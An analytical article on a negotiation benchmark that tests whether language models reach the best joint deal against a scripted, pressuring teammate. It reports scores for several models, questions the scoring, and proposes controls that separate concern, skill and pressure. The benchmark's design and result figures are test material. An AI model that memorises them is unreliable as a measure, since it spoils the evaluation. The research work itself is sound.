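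Each model first attempts the tasks alone, seeing both sides' values, and only the tasks it solves this way count towards its score. Next, it negotiates with a teammate who behaves normally, and then three times with a difficult one. Two language models label each message from the model under test, a third settles disagreements, and the label determines the teammate's next scripted line. The difficult teammate demands a particular split, tries to make the model feel guilty, and threatens to walk away. In the campsite task, it pushes for up to four messages and then accepts any complete split the model proposes. A program checks the final deal.

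A run scores 1 if it ends in the best joint deal, 0.5 if the model holds firm without reaching that deal, and 0 if it gives in to one of the teammate's offers. Wu and colleagues tested 18 models. The five they call frontier models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon) found the best split in 100% of runs when working alone, 84% with a normal teammate, and 14% with the difficult one. With the difficult teammate, they asked about its needs in 99% of runs but accepted a worse offer in 81%.

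The table shows how the runs with the difficult teammate ended for ten of the models.

| Model | Best deal | Held firm without it | Gave in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30% | 46% | 24% | 53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 41% | 8% | 51% | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22% | 35% | 43% | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28% | 4% | 68% | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 40% | 53% | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 36% | 63% | 19 |
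| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 79% | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 6% | 81% | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5% | 7% | 88% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 4% | 90% | 8 |

Nemotron 3 Ultra has the highest score of all 18 models on conflict and the second lowest on the benchmark overall. Conflict is the only one of the eight aspects on which more capable models tended to do worse.

Half credit for holding firm has a large effect on these scores. Claude Haiku 5.5 found the best deal in 1% of runs and still scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, which found it in 13%. If only best deals counted, Nemotron would fall from 53 to 30 and Grok 4.7 would lead. Wu and colleagues justify the half credit by arguing that holding firm protects the team from a worse deal, but their own figures make that doubtful. Deals reached after giving in were worth 93% of the best joint value on average, compared with 90% for deals reached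 after holding firm, and 24% of the runs where the model held firm ended with no deal. The score therefore measures resistance to pressure reasonably well but is a poor measure of joint value. If a run without a deal counts as zero, models with higher conflict scores produced less joint value.

Raising reasoning effort made models give in slightly more often. All six models run at both default and high effort scored lower on conflict at high effort, by 0.3 to 11.7 points, though five of the six improved overall. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in 90% of the time at default effort and 96% at high effort. In paired runs of the same task, the model gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs and only at default effort in 37.

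### Whether giving in is accommodating

The points in the published transcripts often don't show a model putting the other side first, even when it seems to fit the accommodating style by giving up a better deal because the other side insists. The table gives both sides' points, calculated from the values stated in three of the campsite tasks.

| Model | Final deal | Model's points | Teammate's points | Joint value | Benchmark's verdict |
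|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Accepted the teammate's split | 14 | 23 | 37 of 39 | Gave in |
| Gemini 4 Argon, default effort | Held to its own split | 15 | 27 | 42 of 42 | Best deal |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | Accepted the teammate's opening demand | 20 | 17 | 37 of 42 | Gave in |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accepted the teammate's split | 18 | 22 | 40 of 42 | Gave in |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Held to its own split | 27 | 15 | 42 of 42 | Best deal |

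Opus proposed a split worth 15 points to itself and 24 to the teammate, then gave in and accepted one that was worse for both. Someone who cared only about the teammate would have insisted on the original proposal, so concern for the other side can't explain the choice. When Argon gave in, it received 5 points more than when it held firm, and the teammate received 10 fewer. Nemotron and Argon both earned full marks for a best deal, though one of those deals favours the model as heavily as a competitor's would and the other favours the teammate.

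"Yielding", the dual-concern model's name for this style, describes what these models did better than "accommodating" does, because they gave in to demands that often did not serve the teammate's interests. The models had pushed back at least once in 86% of the runs in which they gave in, so in most of them they had noticed that something was wrong with the offer.

Some of the yielding may have been prudent. When the teammate threatened to leave, Opus could take 37 points for certain or insist on 39 and risk ending up with 10 (5 for each side). If the probability that the teammate is bluffing is *p*, insisting is worth 39*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 37 only if *p* is above 27/29, or about 93%. For Astra, which could take 40 or insist on 42, the threshold is 94%. Astra gave this reason for yielding, saying that 40 points were far better than 10. The threat was always a bluff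 in these transcripts, but the models could not have known that. Four of the 13 pairs of people whose recorded negotiations supplied the public tasks did not reach a deal.

Prudence doesn't explain all of this behaviour. At high effort, Argon proposed the best split, then accepted the teammate's opening demand after one flat refusal, before any threat. At its default setting, it first asked what the teammate valued, then kept to the best split when the teammate threatened to leave.

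Only one of the 13 human pairs found the best joint deal, compared with 24% of runs by frontier models on the same tasks. The comparison favours the models, because they were instructed to maximise the total points while the people were bargaining for their own. The models were in effect told to collaborate, since their instructions called for equal concern for both sides. The results therefore mainly show how well a model follows that instruction when someone pushes against it, which limits what the benchmark can reveal about the model's own style.

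### Low skill or high concern

Inferring styles from offers avoids the problem of flattering self-descriptions, but it can confuse concern for the other side with poor bargaining. If A ends up with 6 points and B with 14 in the food-and-firewood task, A may care a great deal about B or may have bargained badly, and A gets the same label either way.

Efficiency helps to separate the two. As the earlier calculation with weights showed, any concern for both sides favours 12 to 12 over 8 to 8, so an 8 to 8 deal must come from something else, such as poor search, caution or giving way. Among efficient deals, the division of points may reflect concern, but it may also reflect bargaining skill. Measuring efficiency alone can't show which of these produced a 6 to 14 deal, because that deal is efficient too.

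Another approach is to give the model the information it lacks and see whether it takes more. Zhang and colleagues calculated what an ideal strategy would earn against their program. They then gave the models the best possible estimate of the program's hidden walk-away value, urgency and stance, and in a separate test the true values. For Claude Opus 4.7, the estimate closed only 1% of the gap to the ideal, but the true values closed all the rest. Because it took the money once it knew how far the program would go, kindness does not explain why it had earned less before. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even with the true values. It could in principle be reluctant to take more, but it walks out of half its possible deals, so it is more likely to be a weak negotiator.

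Working alone is also a useful control. Frontier models in the teamwork benchmark always found the best split by themselves, so poor arithmetic can't explain their failures with the difficult teammate. The control is weaker for other models. On average, the 18 models scored 31 points lower when negotiating with a calm teammate than when working alone, compared with a drop of about 8 points in the other kinds of task. Many models therefore have trouble finding a joint deal through conversation, even when nobody pushes them.

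A researcher could combine several such changes to one task. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that has just accepted a poor deal.

| Change to the task | If the cause is concern for the other side | If the cause is low skill | If the cause is pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model picks the division alone, with everyone's points shown | Still leaves the other side a lot | Does better if the sums are easy | Keeps more |
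| The other side is calm | No change | Little change | Keeps more |
| The other side proposes a deal that is worse for both | Refuses it | May accept it without noticing | May accept it after noticing |
| Nobody benefits from the other side's points | Keeps more | No change | Little change |
| The other side can't leave | No change | Little change | Holds out more often, if it feared losing the deal |

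For the first row, the instructions should tell the model to divide the points as it sees fit. If they ask for the highest total, as in the teamwork benchmark, the model's choice shows how competent it is but not whom it favours. The frontier models' results fit the pressure column in the second and third rows. The change in the last row would show how much of their yielding was caution, because a model that knows its teammate cannot leave can repeat the better offer without risk.
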